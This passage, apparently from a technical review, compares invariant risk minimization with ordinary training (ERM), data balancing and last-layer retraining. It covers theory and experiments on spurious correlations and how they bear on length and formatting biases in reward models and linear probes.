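The second experiment used real sentence pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset, and BERT, a pretrained language model. Dranker and colleagues put an artificial marker in front of each hypothesis. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the marker always pointed to the wrong label, ERM scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5%. A model trained without markers scored 88.9%, so IRM recovered a little under half of the accuracy that ERM lost.

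The third experiment used shortcuts already in the data. To find them, Dranker and colleagues trained a model on the hypothesis alone, then built environments in which its confident guesses were right 70% and 90% of the time. On test examples where the shortcut misled, IRM scored 65.1% and ERM 62.6%, with standard deviations across random seeds of 2.3 and 1.2 points. But IRM scored 6 points lower than ERM where the shortcut pointed to the right answer, and almost 2 points lower where there was no clear shortcut. On two separately built test sets for such shortcuts, IRM did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other.

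The advantage shrank so much partly because the shortcut was less useful to ERM. In the toy problem, as in Colored MNIST, random label flips make the shortcut more reliable than the correct rule. On SNLI, a model can reach about 90% accuracy from the sentences alone, while the marker is right 80% of the time on average. Preference data are noisier than SNLI, as the disagreements among InstructGPT's contractors suggest, so a reward model has a weaker signal to compete with shortcuts such as length or formatting.

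Dranker and colleagues also varied the data and found that IRM did best relative to ERM when most examples contained the shortcut, when the shortcut was strong, and when the training set was large. These experiments required smaller training sets, and some IRM runs then fell to near-chance accuracy even on their training data.

### Stronger training as an explanation

Invariance methods may often have failed to beat ERM because modern networks trained with ERM already handle the shifts, because the benchmarks lack any shift that makes reliance on spurious features hurt performance, or because the methods fail to learn invariant features.

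The evidence for ERM's strength has grown since DomainBed. Teterwak and colleagues improved ERM without using information about environments. They trained for longer, retrained on the validation data after fixing the training length, started from better pretrained weights, and averaged the network's weights during training. For ResNet-50, the network in DomainBed's main comparisons, average accuracy on the five natural datasets rose from 64.2% to 68.9%. Without weight averaging, the improved version reached 65.9%. Adding CORAL to an earlier weight-averaging method raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, about as much as adding it to plain ERM did.

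Pretraining mattered even more. With the improved recipe and a larger network (a vision transformer), the average was 65.3% when the network started from weights trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.4 million photographs. It was 76.9% with weights from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, and 78.6% with weights from DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million selected images. The 13-point gain from ImageNet to DINOv2 weights is much larger than the gain from any invariance penalty in these comparisons.

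But a network pretrained on much of the web may already have been trained on images from the "new" environment. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for copies of test images and found near-duplicates for 7.5% to 9% of those they sampled from PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet. On PACS, CLIP scored 96.1% without training on the task's own images and 96.2% with it, so that training added almost nothing. On Terra Incognita, where the search found no duplicates, the same kind of training raised CLIP's score from 23.1% to 59.5%.

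Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, also found that pretrained weights leak information about the test data. They would prefer to train from scratch, but datasets such as PACS are too small for that. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, compared training on different mixes of natural images and artistic renditions. They concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new conditions.

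That conclusion seems a little too strong given the results of Teterwak and colleagues. Switching from the pretrained ResNet-50 to DINOv2 raised accuracy from 89.4% to 95.9% on tumor slides and from 48.1% to 54.8% on satellite images. The search found no duplicates for either, so pretraining appears to supply useful features as well as leaked answers.

Reward models get the same benefit, because developers build them from language models trained on text in every common format. Such a model may recognize a correct answer whether it comes as a list or a paragraph. But it still learns how much to reward lists from the preference data, and better features do not stop it from learning a bias in those data.

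### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

When researchers plot many models by their accuracy on familiar data (new examples from the training environments) and on unfamiliar data, the points often fall near a rising line. This pattern is called *accuracy on the line*. It is surprising if spurious features matter, because relying on them should raise a model's accuracy on familiar data and lower it on unfamiliar data.

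The two-bit problem shows how a benchmark can produce the pattern anyway. ERM's prediction always has the sign of the color bit, so its accuracy in any environment equals the reliability of color there, which is 85% on the pooled training data. The digit rule is right 75% of the time everywhere. Suppose color is 80% reliable in the test environment, instead of 10% as before. ERM's accuracy drops from 85% to 80%, but it still beats the digit rule despite relying on the spurious feature. The ranking reverses only when color's reliability falls below 75%. A drop in ERM's accuracy, which is the entry condition for WILDS, is therefore not enough to make a dataset a test of invariance.

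Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived general conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that, in simple terms, the spurious relation must reverse in the new environment or become weak enough relative to the noise. Accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets still show it. On those datasets, a tie between IRM and ERM, or even a win for ERM, is weak evidence of which method relies on spurious features.

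Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after the diagnosis. A test at another hospital that treats patients the same way would give the model credit for finding the tube. A useful test needs X-rays taken before treatment.

Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset built around a reversal, and its results partly support the view that the other datasets are the problem. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose hyperparameters using data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%, by far IRM's largest lead on any of the seven datasets. When they used only the training environments to choose, the lead disappeared. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*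 (2022) reports that the choice of training environments matters too. Adding an environment in which color was less reliable still left a large gap between the worst and the typical result, while adding one in which color was reversed nearly closed the gap for all the methods.

### What an average can hide

Accuracy on the line is common but not universal. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (2022), by Teney, Oh and Abbasnejad, cites one explanation for the rising lines in earlier studies, which is that many benchmarks contain only mild shifts. They found the opposite pattern on the WILDS tumor data, where some models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy at the new hospital. They suggest that previous studies missed such cases by comparing a biased selection of models.

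The choice of test examples can also conceal the pattern. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method for finding the pattern in existing benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which unfamiliar examples each one classified correctly. OODSelect then searches for a subset of those examples, of a given size, on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy on familiar examples. To guard against chance patterns, they measured the final correlation on models not used in the search.

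On chest X-rays, the correlation between models' performance at familiar hospitals and at the new one was 0.86 over all 71,433 unfamiliar images. On a subset of 55,000 of them (77%), it was −0.60, so models that did better at familiar hospitals tended to do worse on these images. The remaining images were enough to hide this in the overall correlation. The method also found a subset containing about half of the comments in CivilComments, but only about 6% of the images in PACS.

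A search for bad subsets will find some, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, which is evidence against label errors or difficulty alone as the explanation for the negative correlation. The negative correlation was weaker but still present when the search and the check used different families of network architectures. There is less evidence about what the models relied on. The chest X-ray subset had a higher proportion of patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs (68%, compared with 61% overall), but that doesn't identify the shortcut. The researchers also asked language and vision models to describe the subsets, but the descriptions were unreliable.

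They also tested pretrained vision-language models without training them on the task. Models that were more accurate on familiar images again tended to be more accurate on the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution against reading this as robustness, because these models may have seen all the images in pretraining, or may find the "familiar" ones just as unfamiliar as the rest.

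Averages can mislead in the same way when developers evaluate reward models. The model that Wang and colleagues tested has an average accuracy of 66.9% over the three style conditions of RM-Bench, but its accuracy falls below chance when the incorrect response has the richer style. Reinforcement learning favors responses that score too highly, so it does not sample the three conditions evenly. A harmful shift is therefore likely for reward models even when the benchmark lacks one.

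### Failures of the methods themselves

A lack of shifts in the benchmarks cannot explain all of the poor results. If relying on the spurious feature never hurts accuracy on a benchmark, a working invariance method should lose only the accuracy that came from the information it discards. In the two-bit example with color 80% reliable, that loss is 5 points. On RxRx1, IRM scored 8.2% and ERM scored 29.9%. A gap that large suggests that IRM's penalty also disrupted the learning of features that do carry over, although poor tuning could have contributed.

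The language experiments are stronger evidence because Dranker and colleagues knew the shortcut, built the training environments around it and tested on examples where relying on it led to errors. IRM still removed less than half of the damage from an artificial marker, and its gain on natural shortcuts was about as large as the variation between random seeds. Theoretical reasons for this include that two environments may be too few and that a network can satisfy IRMv1's penalty without becoming invariant.

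These results matter more for alignment than the ties on PACS or Office-Home. Those datasets have no harmful shift, so a tie on them doesn't show whether the same penalty would help a reward model. The weak results on text involve a pretrained language model and a known bias that reverses, which is much closer to the intended use. However, the model is from the 2018 era, and larger models may learn the correct rule well enough that both methods improve.

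### Balancing the data

When researchers know the spurious attribute and have recorded it for each example, much simpler methods work. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared specialized methods with ordinary training on data they had balanced, either by discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size or by giving examples from small groups more weight. Balancing matched the best existing methods' accuracy on the worst group, trained faster and added no hyperparameters.

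In the two-bit problem, balancing the data makes ERM find the same rule as IRM. Balancing divides the data into four groups by label and color and gives every group the same total weight. Color then agrees with the label exactly half the time, so it carries no information about the label, and ERM's best prediction becomes 0.5 · X₁, with a loss of 0.375 in every environment. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons in which the longer answer won 60, discarding 20 of those 60 leaves a 40:40 split, and the best length bonus falls from 0.405 to zero.

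Discarding data to make groups equal in size can remove most of the training set. In the pooled two-bit data, color disagrees with the label in 15% of examples, so equal groups leave only 30% of the data. In Waterbirds, the smallest group has 56 images, so equal groups leave 224 of 4,795. Even so, *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can lower the worst group's error. The proof covers a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin, on data with heavy tails, where extreme examples are fairly common. The largest groups contain the most extreme examples, and those can determine where such a classifier draws its boundary.

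Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels were more useful for choosing among trained models than for training them. A developer who can record length or formatting for only a small part of the data might therefore do best to use that part for validation.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce:

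score = w · Φ(x)

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes Deep Feature Reweighting. Researchers first train the whole network with ERM on the original, unbalanced data. They then freeze Φ and refit only w on a small dataset with groups of equal size. This can greatly reduce errors on the worst group.

The second step cannot create a feature the network lacks. If ERM had learned to detect only backgrounds, no choice of w would let the network recognize a waterbird on land, and it could do no better than chance on balanced data. A large improvement after refitting w therefore means that the frozen layers already contained information about the bird itself, but ERM had given it too little weight.

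The two-bit problem shows this in numbers. Written as a weighted sum, the ERM solution on the pooled data is

0.291 · X₁ + 0.598 · X₂

The digit is present, but the larger weight on color decides every prediction. Refitting the two weights on balanced data gives 0.5 · X₁ + 0 · X₂. If Φ had kept only color, refitting would give color a weight of zero, and the rule would always predict 0.

If a network trained with ERM has already learned the useful features, its failures may come from how its final layer weights features. Invariance methods try to stop the network from learning spurious features, at the risk of damaging useful ones. Retraining only the final layer takes less compute and may be enough. A reward model usually has the same structure, with a small final layer that turns a language model's activations into a score. A linear probe is even closer, since its developers leave the language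 model fixed and learn only the weights w. Training a probe on data balanced for length or format therefore amounts to last-layer retraining.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and examined why it works. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but that the resulting classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations. One possible reason is that a real network, unlike the two-bit problem, may mix the right and wrong information in a single feature, and then no set of weights can keep one and drop the other.

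Both remedies also need a list of the attributes to correct. Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, point out that Waterbirds, the most widely used dataset for this problem, tests only one shortcut, the background. Real images contain several, and a method that suppresses one may strengthen another. To test for this, they built UrbanCars, in which both the background and a second object predict the label. Preference data have at least as many possible shortcuts, including length, lists, confident tone and agreement with the user. Five binary attributes and a binary label make 64 groups, some of which may contain hardly any examples to balance.

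## When there are too few training environments or they differ too little

The two-bit problem has one spurious feature, and IRM solves it with two training environments. Text has many presentation features that a model can combine, so two environments may be too few. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many environments IRM needs.

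### A threshold for the number of environments

In their model, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two groups of features with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise:

invariant features = y · μ + noise with variance σ²

spurious features = y · μ_e + noise with variance σ_e²

The values of μ and σ² are the same in every environment e, while those of μ_e and σ_e² vary. The learner receives only a mixture of all the features and has to find useful combinations itself. It has unlimited data, so any failure comes from IRM's objective.

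Let d be the number of spurious features and E the number of training environments. For linear mixtures and linear predictors, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if E is greater than d, then under mild conditions every predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features, except a trivial one that ignores its input. They also prove that if E is d or less, some combination of spurious features satisfies the constraint, and adding it to the invariant features lowers the training error. IRM minimizes training error subject to its constraint, so it uses the spurious combination.

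The threshold comes from counting equations. Take a weighted sum of the spurious features, with weights p whose squares add up to 1. It has mean p · μ_e for positive examples and variance σ_e². The best classifier multiplies a feature with mean m and variance v by 2m/v, so IRM accepts the sum if this ratio is the same in every environment:

p · μ_e = c · σ_e² for every training environment e

This gives E equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights in p and the constant c. They always have a non-zero solution when E is d or less. With more than d environments, usually only p = 0 is left. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that for nonlinear features, even having that many gives no guarantee.

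### A spurious combination that looks invariant

Suppose a classifier must separate good answers (+1) from bad ones (−1), and the two spurious features are formatting and confident tone, each with variance 1. In the first environment, good answers average 2 on formatting and 1 on tone. In the second, they average 1 on formatting and 2 on tone. Bad answers have the negatives of these averages. A third feature, correctness, also has variance 1 and averages 1 for good answers and −1 for bad ones in every environment.

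Formatting alone fails IRM's test, because its best weight is 4 in the first environment and 2 in the second. Tone fails for the same reason. But consider their normalized sum:

s = (formatting + tone) / √2

For good answers, the mean of s is (2 + 1)/√2 = 2.12 in the first environment and (1 + 2)/√2 = 2.12 in the second. Its variance is 1 and its best weight is 4.24 in both environments, so it looks perfectly invariant. It also predicts better than correctness does, as its sign is right 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the sign of correctness.

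IRM therefore uses both features, with the score 2 · correctness + 4.24 · s, which is right 99% of the time. It gains nothing from keeping the two environments separate, because linear ERM trained on equal amounts of data from each learns the same rule. The environments are mirror images of each other, so ERM gives formatting and tone equal weights.

Now suppose the spurious relations reverse, so that good answers average −2 on formatting and −1 on tone. The mean of s becomes −2.12, and its sign is wrong 98% of the time. The combined rule is wrong 93% of the time, while correctness alone is still wrong only 16% of the time.

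A third training environment can expose the problem. If good answers there average 1 on formatting and −1 on tone, the mean of s is 0. Its best weight is then 0 instead of 4.24, so IRM rejects it. No other combination of the two features can replace it. A sum a · formatting + b · tone would need the same mean in all three environments:

2a + b = a + 2b = a − b

The first equality gives a = b, and the second then gives 3a = 0, so both weights are zero.

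Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold on simulated data with six spurious and three invariant features. In training, the spurious features allowed 99.8% accuracy and the invariant ones 71.9%. With up to six environments, IRM generally did as badly as ERM when the spurious relations reversed, although it occasionally reached the invariant solution with six. With seven or more, it did far better than ERM, but training still often ended at the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty weight and learning rate carefully.

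### Why diversity matters more than number

A third environment can look very different from the first two and still not help. If good answers there average 3 on formatting and 0 on tone, the mean of s is still 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, so IRM still accepts s. The theorem's "mild conditions" exclude such cases, in which the new averages lie on the straight line through the old ones.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use a separation parameter, γ, to measure how much the environments differ. For each spurious feature, they take its average given the invariant features and find the gap between the environments where this average is highest and lowest. The parameter γ is the typical size (root mean square) of the largest such gap. In the example, γ is proportional to the largest difference between environments in average formatting or tone.

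If γ is zero because the environments do not differ, no amount of data reveals which features are invariant. If it is positive, the critical number of samples per environment is

n* ∝ k(D − k) / (E · γ²)

where D is the total number of dimensions and k the number of invariant ones. With fewer than half of n*, no method can reliably find the invariant features. With more than twice n*, some method can, although it may be very slow. Halving γ quadruples the samples needed in each environment, whereas halving the number of environments only doubles them. Four environments with γ = 0.6 need as many samples each as 144 environments with γ = 0.1. The total number of examples, E · n*, depends on γ but not on the number of environments.

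This result assumes that the environments differ enough in every spurious direction, which a large γ does not guarantee. We can measure this by taking the spurious direction in which the environments differ least and summing the squared differences between their averages along it, over all pairs of environments. The table shows this sum for several choices of the third environment.

| Third environment (formatting, tone) | Mean of s there | Largest gap in one feature | Variation in the least varied direction |
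|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 2.12 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 3 | 1.92 |

Adding (3, 0) doubles the largest gap but exposes nothing, whereas adding (1, 1) exposes s without changing the gap. The number of environments still matters even when they are diverse, because E environments can differ in at most E − 1 independent directions. Varying all the spurious dimensions therefore requires at least one more environment than there are such dimensions, which is again the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

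A method needs fewer environments when it must keep or drop each feature whole. In the example, two environments are enough to reject formatting and tone separately, but not their sum. Zhou and colleagues' standard simulation had 4 invariant features, 16 spurious ones and only 4 environments. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features found from 20%, which is chance, to 100%. Increasing the sample size from 200 to 2,000 raised that share from 70% to 100%.

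Their results on Colored MNIST are less clear. The table gives accuracy (%) under a changed color relation at γ = 0.4, for two training set sizes.

| Method | 500 samples | 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Network that sees only gray images | 82.0 | 93.0 |
| IRM | 72.0 | 91.0 |
| ERM | 69.0 | 90.0 |

IRM's gap to the gray-image network shrinks from 10 points to 2, as the theory predicts. But ERM gains 21 points from the extra data and IRM gains 19, so the improvement is not specific to invariance. The labels must also be much cleaner than in the original Colored MNIST, where no rule based on the digit alone can exceed 75% accuracy.

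Greater diversity also helped ERM about as much as it helped IRM. With 2,000 samples, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased accuracy on the worst group from 61% to 84% for IRM and from 54% to 76% for ERM. At γ = 0 the environments contain no information about which feature is invariant, so IRM's seven-point lead there must have another cause. The comparisons on celebrity photos and Waterbirds are weaker evidence, because the "high diversity" versions also had a weaker spurious correlation overall.

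### When finding the invariant features takes too long

Even when the data determine the invariant features, finding them may take too much computation. An exhaustive search for 4 features out of 20 has to check 4,845 combinations, but a search for 10 out of 100 has to check about 17 trillion. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

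They also prove that such a gap is unavoidable in some cases, assuming that no fast method can solve a search problem in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few features among very many. To this problem they add a spurious feature whose relation to the label differs between environments, and two environments are enough. Exhaustive search can still find the hidden combination from a moderate number of samples, but a fast method that found it would also solve the original problem.

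A related result rests on a more standard assumption. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant linear predictor exists is NP-hard, even with two environments. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can solve every case.

Both results concern the worst case, and Zhou and colleagues caution against applying theirs to typical datasets. If each spurious feature's correlation with the label changes visibly between environments, comparing correlations quickly identifies the spurious features. For reward models, a more immediate problem is that these correlations may not change visibly between the available environments.

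### Possible environments for preference data

Nobody has a general method for choosing environments. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who found no "golden recipe" for choosing them in the social sciences. Lopez-Paz adds that simple labels leave the problem badly underdetermined because each provides only a few bits of information. A preference comparison, for example, provides at most one bit.

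Existing datasets are one candidate. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared seven of them. For each dataset, they trained a small network to describe the differences between paired responses using 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. They then estimated how each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

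Tone would be easy to identify as a spurious feature with these datasets, because flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and on LMArena, where users vote between chatbot answers, but hurt it in HH-RLHF and PRISM, whose annotators worked on dedicated feedback projects. Structured formatting would be harder to identify, because raters preferred it across the datasets. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raised the predicted win rate by 19 points. In Community Alignment, another of the seven datasets, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points.

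The effect of formatting differs in size between datasets, and IRM's constraint is strict enough to reject formatting for that reason. But Movva and colleagues found that preferences in general varied greatly in size, so the same constraint would probably reject directness and relevance too. A looser test that checks only the direction of an effect would accept all three. It would also reject some features that a developer wants to keep, because their effects change direction between datasets. For example, annotators in HH-RLHF preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, while LMArena users voted against refusals, often in favor of toxic content.

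Having only seven datasets is a further limit. Many of the 32 features describe substance and some overlap, so the number of independent presentation features is uncertain. If there were ten, a linear method that can combine them freely would need eleven environments, while seven datasets could cover at most six features.

Annotator pools can differ in their taste for formatting, but only if developers form them deliberately. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, and individuals differed far more on this preference than on any other. Random pools of 100 people would each contain about 18 such annotators, give or take four, so the pools would hardly differ. Sorting annotators by this preference would produce two very different environments, but developers would do this only if they already suspected formatting.

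Prompt sources differ in topic, but how developers generate the responses matters at least as much. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled responses from 21 models, and those responses differ in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content than in style. If both responses in nearly every pair have the same style, developers can learn little from the pairs about whether people prefer that style.

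Vocabulary and conventions of politeness differ between languages, so using different languages as training environments may expose a reward model's reliance on particular phrases. It will not expose reliance on length if annotators in every language favor longer answers.

Sorting comparisons into environments by length difference does not expose a length bias, because sorting examples by an input cannot change the relation between that input and the label. Suppose the longer answer wins 55% of the time when the difference is under 100 words and 65% of the time when it is larger. If developers put these two kinds of comparison in separate environments, a rule that gives the longer answer a small bonus for a small difference and a larger bonus for a large one is optimal in both.

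Developers could instead sort comparisons by length and outcome together. If the longer answer won 60 of 100 comparisons, they could form one environment where it won 45 of 50 and another where it won 15 of 50. Length would be a reliable sign of quality in the first and misleading in the second, so training with IRM could remove the model's reliance on it. But developers who can sort the data this way can also balance it by length and outcome, which removes the length bonus without IRM.

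Lopez-Paz suggests another way to create environments for language models, which is to ask the same question with different personas, framings or languages and keep what the answers have in common. This could reveal that a model's answer depends on the framing. But the contexts of a single model are not independent sources, as Lopez-Paz acknowledges, and they cannot expose an error that runs through all of its training data. For example, a language model that grades responses as a doctor, a lawyer and a teacher may favor the longer response in all three roles.

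### What it takes to identify substance in preference data

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove two theorems about when preference data determine the features that a reward model should use. They assume that hidden variables, some of them spurious, generate each text.

The first theorem covers a known bias. Developers record a stand-in S for the bias, such as response length, and the non-spurious variables are defined as those independent of S. The theorem states that the data determine these variables, up to an invertible transformation, if S takes at least two values and affects the spurious variables richly enough. Two values are enough regardless of the number of spurious variables, which seems to contradict the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

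The difference is that "richly enough" requires any event that depends on the spurious variables to change in probability when S changes. The example with formatting and tone breaks this condition, because "s is greater than 2" is equally likely in both environments. Taken literally, the condition fails even for a single variable. For example, if its values form a bell curve around −1 in short answers and an equally wide one around +1 in long answers, they fall between −0.5 and 0.5 equally often in both.

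The definition of "non-spurious" is also narrow. If thorough answers tend to be longer, the method treats thoroughness as spurious because it is not independent of length.

The second theorem relies on differences between annotators and doesn't require a record of the bias. Each annotator's reward must be a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, and the weights must vary enough between annotators. Every annotator must care about all the non-spurious variables, and no spurious variable may influence every annotator. Under these conditions, the non-spurious variables are the ones that influence every annotator's reward.

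The theorem's last condition requires that, for each spurious variable, at least one annotator is indifferent to it. Annotators with opposite tastes don't meet this condition, because someone who prefers paragraphs is influenced by formatting just as much as someone who prefers lists. If everyone likes longer answers even slightly, length counts as a genuine factor. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor everyone considers is indistinguishable from a genuine one.

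Their experiments on text test only the case of a known bias. In one, they added "Yes, you are right." mostly to the preferred answers in training, then weakened or reversed this pattern in the test. The lowest accuracy was 63% for their method, 54% for a reward model with an invariance penalty and 47% for an ordinary one. In a second experiment, the concepts mentioned in shoe reviews predicted the label in training, and the lowest accuracies were 60%, 34% and 31%. The method clearly helps, but 63% is modest for a choice between two answers. In both experiments, the researchers had also introduced the bias themselves and knew what to record.

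### How far the problem extends to reward models and probes

The same failure applies almost fully to reward models trained on existing preference data, because the biases that matter most, such as those toward length and formatting, are common to most of the available sources. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) point out in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* that when the training domains do not determine the error in a new one, more samples cannot remove the uncertainty and can at best limit the worst case. In one of their examples, a classifier was wrong 1% and 4% of the time in two training domains and 49% of the time in the target domain, because it relied on a feature that was almost free of noise in both training domains and very noisy in the target.

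The failure is less severe when developers can name a bias and vary it by itself, for instance by rewriting responses to change the bias while keeping the label the same. The linear theorem describes biases that nobody has separated and that a model can combine freely.

Linear probes match the theorem's assumptions more closely than reward models do, because a probe is a weighted sum of activations. A probe trained on two datasets could rely on a mixture of topic and template that predicts the label equally well in both. But a developer can easily make twenty environments instead of two by having a language model rewrite the same harmful and harmless requests as emails, forum posts, code comments or translations. Twenty templates that differ only in their greeting, however, would be no better than the third environment at (3, 0).

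Developers can check before training whether the environments differ enough. In each environment, they can subtract the average activations for harmless texts from the average for harmful ones, then count the directions in which this difference varies between environments. The directions in which it stays fixed contain the substance, along with any differences in presentation that are the same in every environment.

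## When a penalty is satisfied without the intended invariance

More varied environments help only if the training objective makes use of them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to shortcuts in text classification, names such variation as a condition for the method's success. Even when this condition holds and data are unlimited, training can produce a predictor that relies on the spurious feature, because a predictor can achieve a low value on an objective such as IRMv1 or V-REx without being invariant.

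### A rule that IRM rejects and IRMv1 accepts

In the two-bit problem, IRM and IRMv1 agreed when the digit bit X₁ was right 75% of the time. Kamath and colleagues also studied a version in which the digit bit is right 90% of the time. The color bit X₂ is right 80% of the time in one training environment, (0.1, 0.2), and 75% of the time in the other, (0.1, 0.25). The digit is now the better predictor even in training, so the problem looks easier.

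Full IRM keeps only the digit and predicts 0.8 · X₁, with a loss of 0.18 in every environment. IRMv1 asks only that rescaling all the predictions should not reduce the error. For a rule w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, let a = 0.8 be the average of X₁Y, and let b be the average of X₂Y, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. The penalty is zero if, in both environments,

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab · w₁w₂ = a · w₁ + b · w₂

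Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 2a · w₁w₂ = w₂. Setting w₂ = 0 solves it and gives either the digit rule or the rule that always predicts 0. But w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625 solves it too, and the original equation then requires

w₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²) = 0.109, so w₂ = ±0.331

The rule with w₂ = +0.331 has zero penalty and a lower training loss than the digit rule, so IRMv1 with a very large λ selects it. This is the same as IRM restricted to linear classifiers.

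| Method | Weight on digit | Weight on color | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.800 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM in the last column, but the predictions they list give 0.30. With either figure, IRMv1 does worse than ERM when the color relation reverses. Increasing λ worsens the result because it raises the weight on color, from 0.246 at λ = 0 to 0.331 as λ goes to infinity.

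The rule passes because two errors cancel. When both bits are +1, it predicts 0.956, but the average label is 0.946 in one environment and 0.929 in the other. When the digit is +1 and the color is −1, it predicts 0.294, but the average labels are 0.385 and 0.5. Shrinking all the predictions would improve the first case and worsen the second by the same amount. Full IRM compares each prediction with the average label for that prediction, so it detects both errors.

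Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the problem to the right-hand side of IRMv1's constraint. With squared loss and a prediction o, full IRM requires E_e[Y | o] = o. The right-hand side is the same in every environment, so the left-hand side must be too. IRMv1 requires only E_e[oY] = E_e[o²], and both sides of that equation can change from one environment to the next.

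One proposal is to require E_e[oY] itself to be equal across environments. In the two-bit problem this means 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0.8w₁ + 0.5w₂, so w₂ must be zero. But the condition assumes that the invariant features predict the label equally strongly in every environment. A correct reward model would violate it if one data source contained clear cases and another contained near-ties.

Adding environments does not fix IRMv1 here. When w₁ = 1/(2a), the color's reliability drops out of the equation, so the rule has zero penalty in every environment where the digit is 90% reliable. IRMv1 still selects this rule if color predicts the label correctly more than about 72% of the time in each training environment.

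The extra solutions exist only if the digit predicts the label correctly more than 85.4% of the time, so they did not appear in the original problem. For logistic loss, the kind reward models use, the threshold is about 92.3%. In experiments on Colored MNIST, Kamath and colleagues found a milder failure than the calculation predicts. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original version, but on the version with cleaner labels the two did about equally well after the color flip. The failure was clearer when the network processed digit and color separately, as in the two-bit problem.

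### Invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM's constraint excludes the spurious features when the predictors are linear and there are enough varied environments. For nonlinear predictors, they prove something close to the opposite. Their data again contain d spurious features, with Gaussian noise around a mean that differs between environments. Suppose the noise has variance 1.

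They draw a ball of radius √(εd) around each training average, where ε is any number above 1, and construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features when an example's spurious features fall inside a ball. Otherwise, the predictor uses the ERM rule, which includes the spurious features.

In high dimensions, almost every training example lies at a distance of about √d from its environment's average, so slightly larger balls contain nearly all of them. The share left outside is at most

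p = exp(−d · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

With 100 spurious features and ε = 2, p is about 4 in a million. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks in proportion to p², so it is practically zero. The predictor may even have a lower training loss than the truly invariant one, because the ERM rule does better on the few examples outside the balls.

In the same case, typical training examples lie 10 units from their environment's average. If there are two training environments and a new environment's average is at least 34 units from both training averages, at least 98% of the new examples fall outside the balls, and the predictor treats them as ERM would. The error rate exceeds 95% if the spurious relations also reverse strongly enough and the training environments were similar enough for one ERM rule to work in both.

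V-REx does not rule out this predictor either. The predictor's error rate can differ between training environments only because of the share p of the data that lies outside the balls, so the variance of the error rate is at most p²/4.

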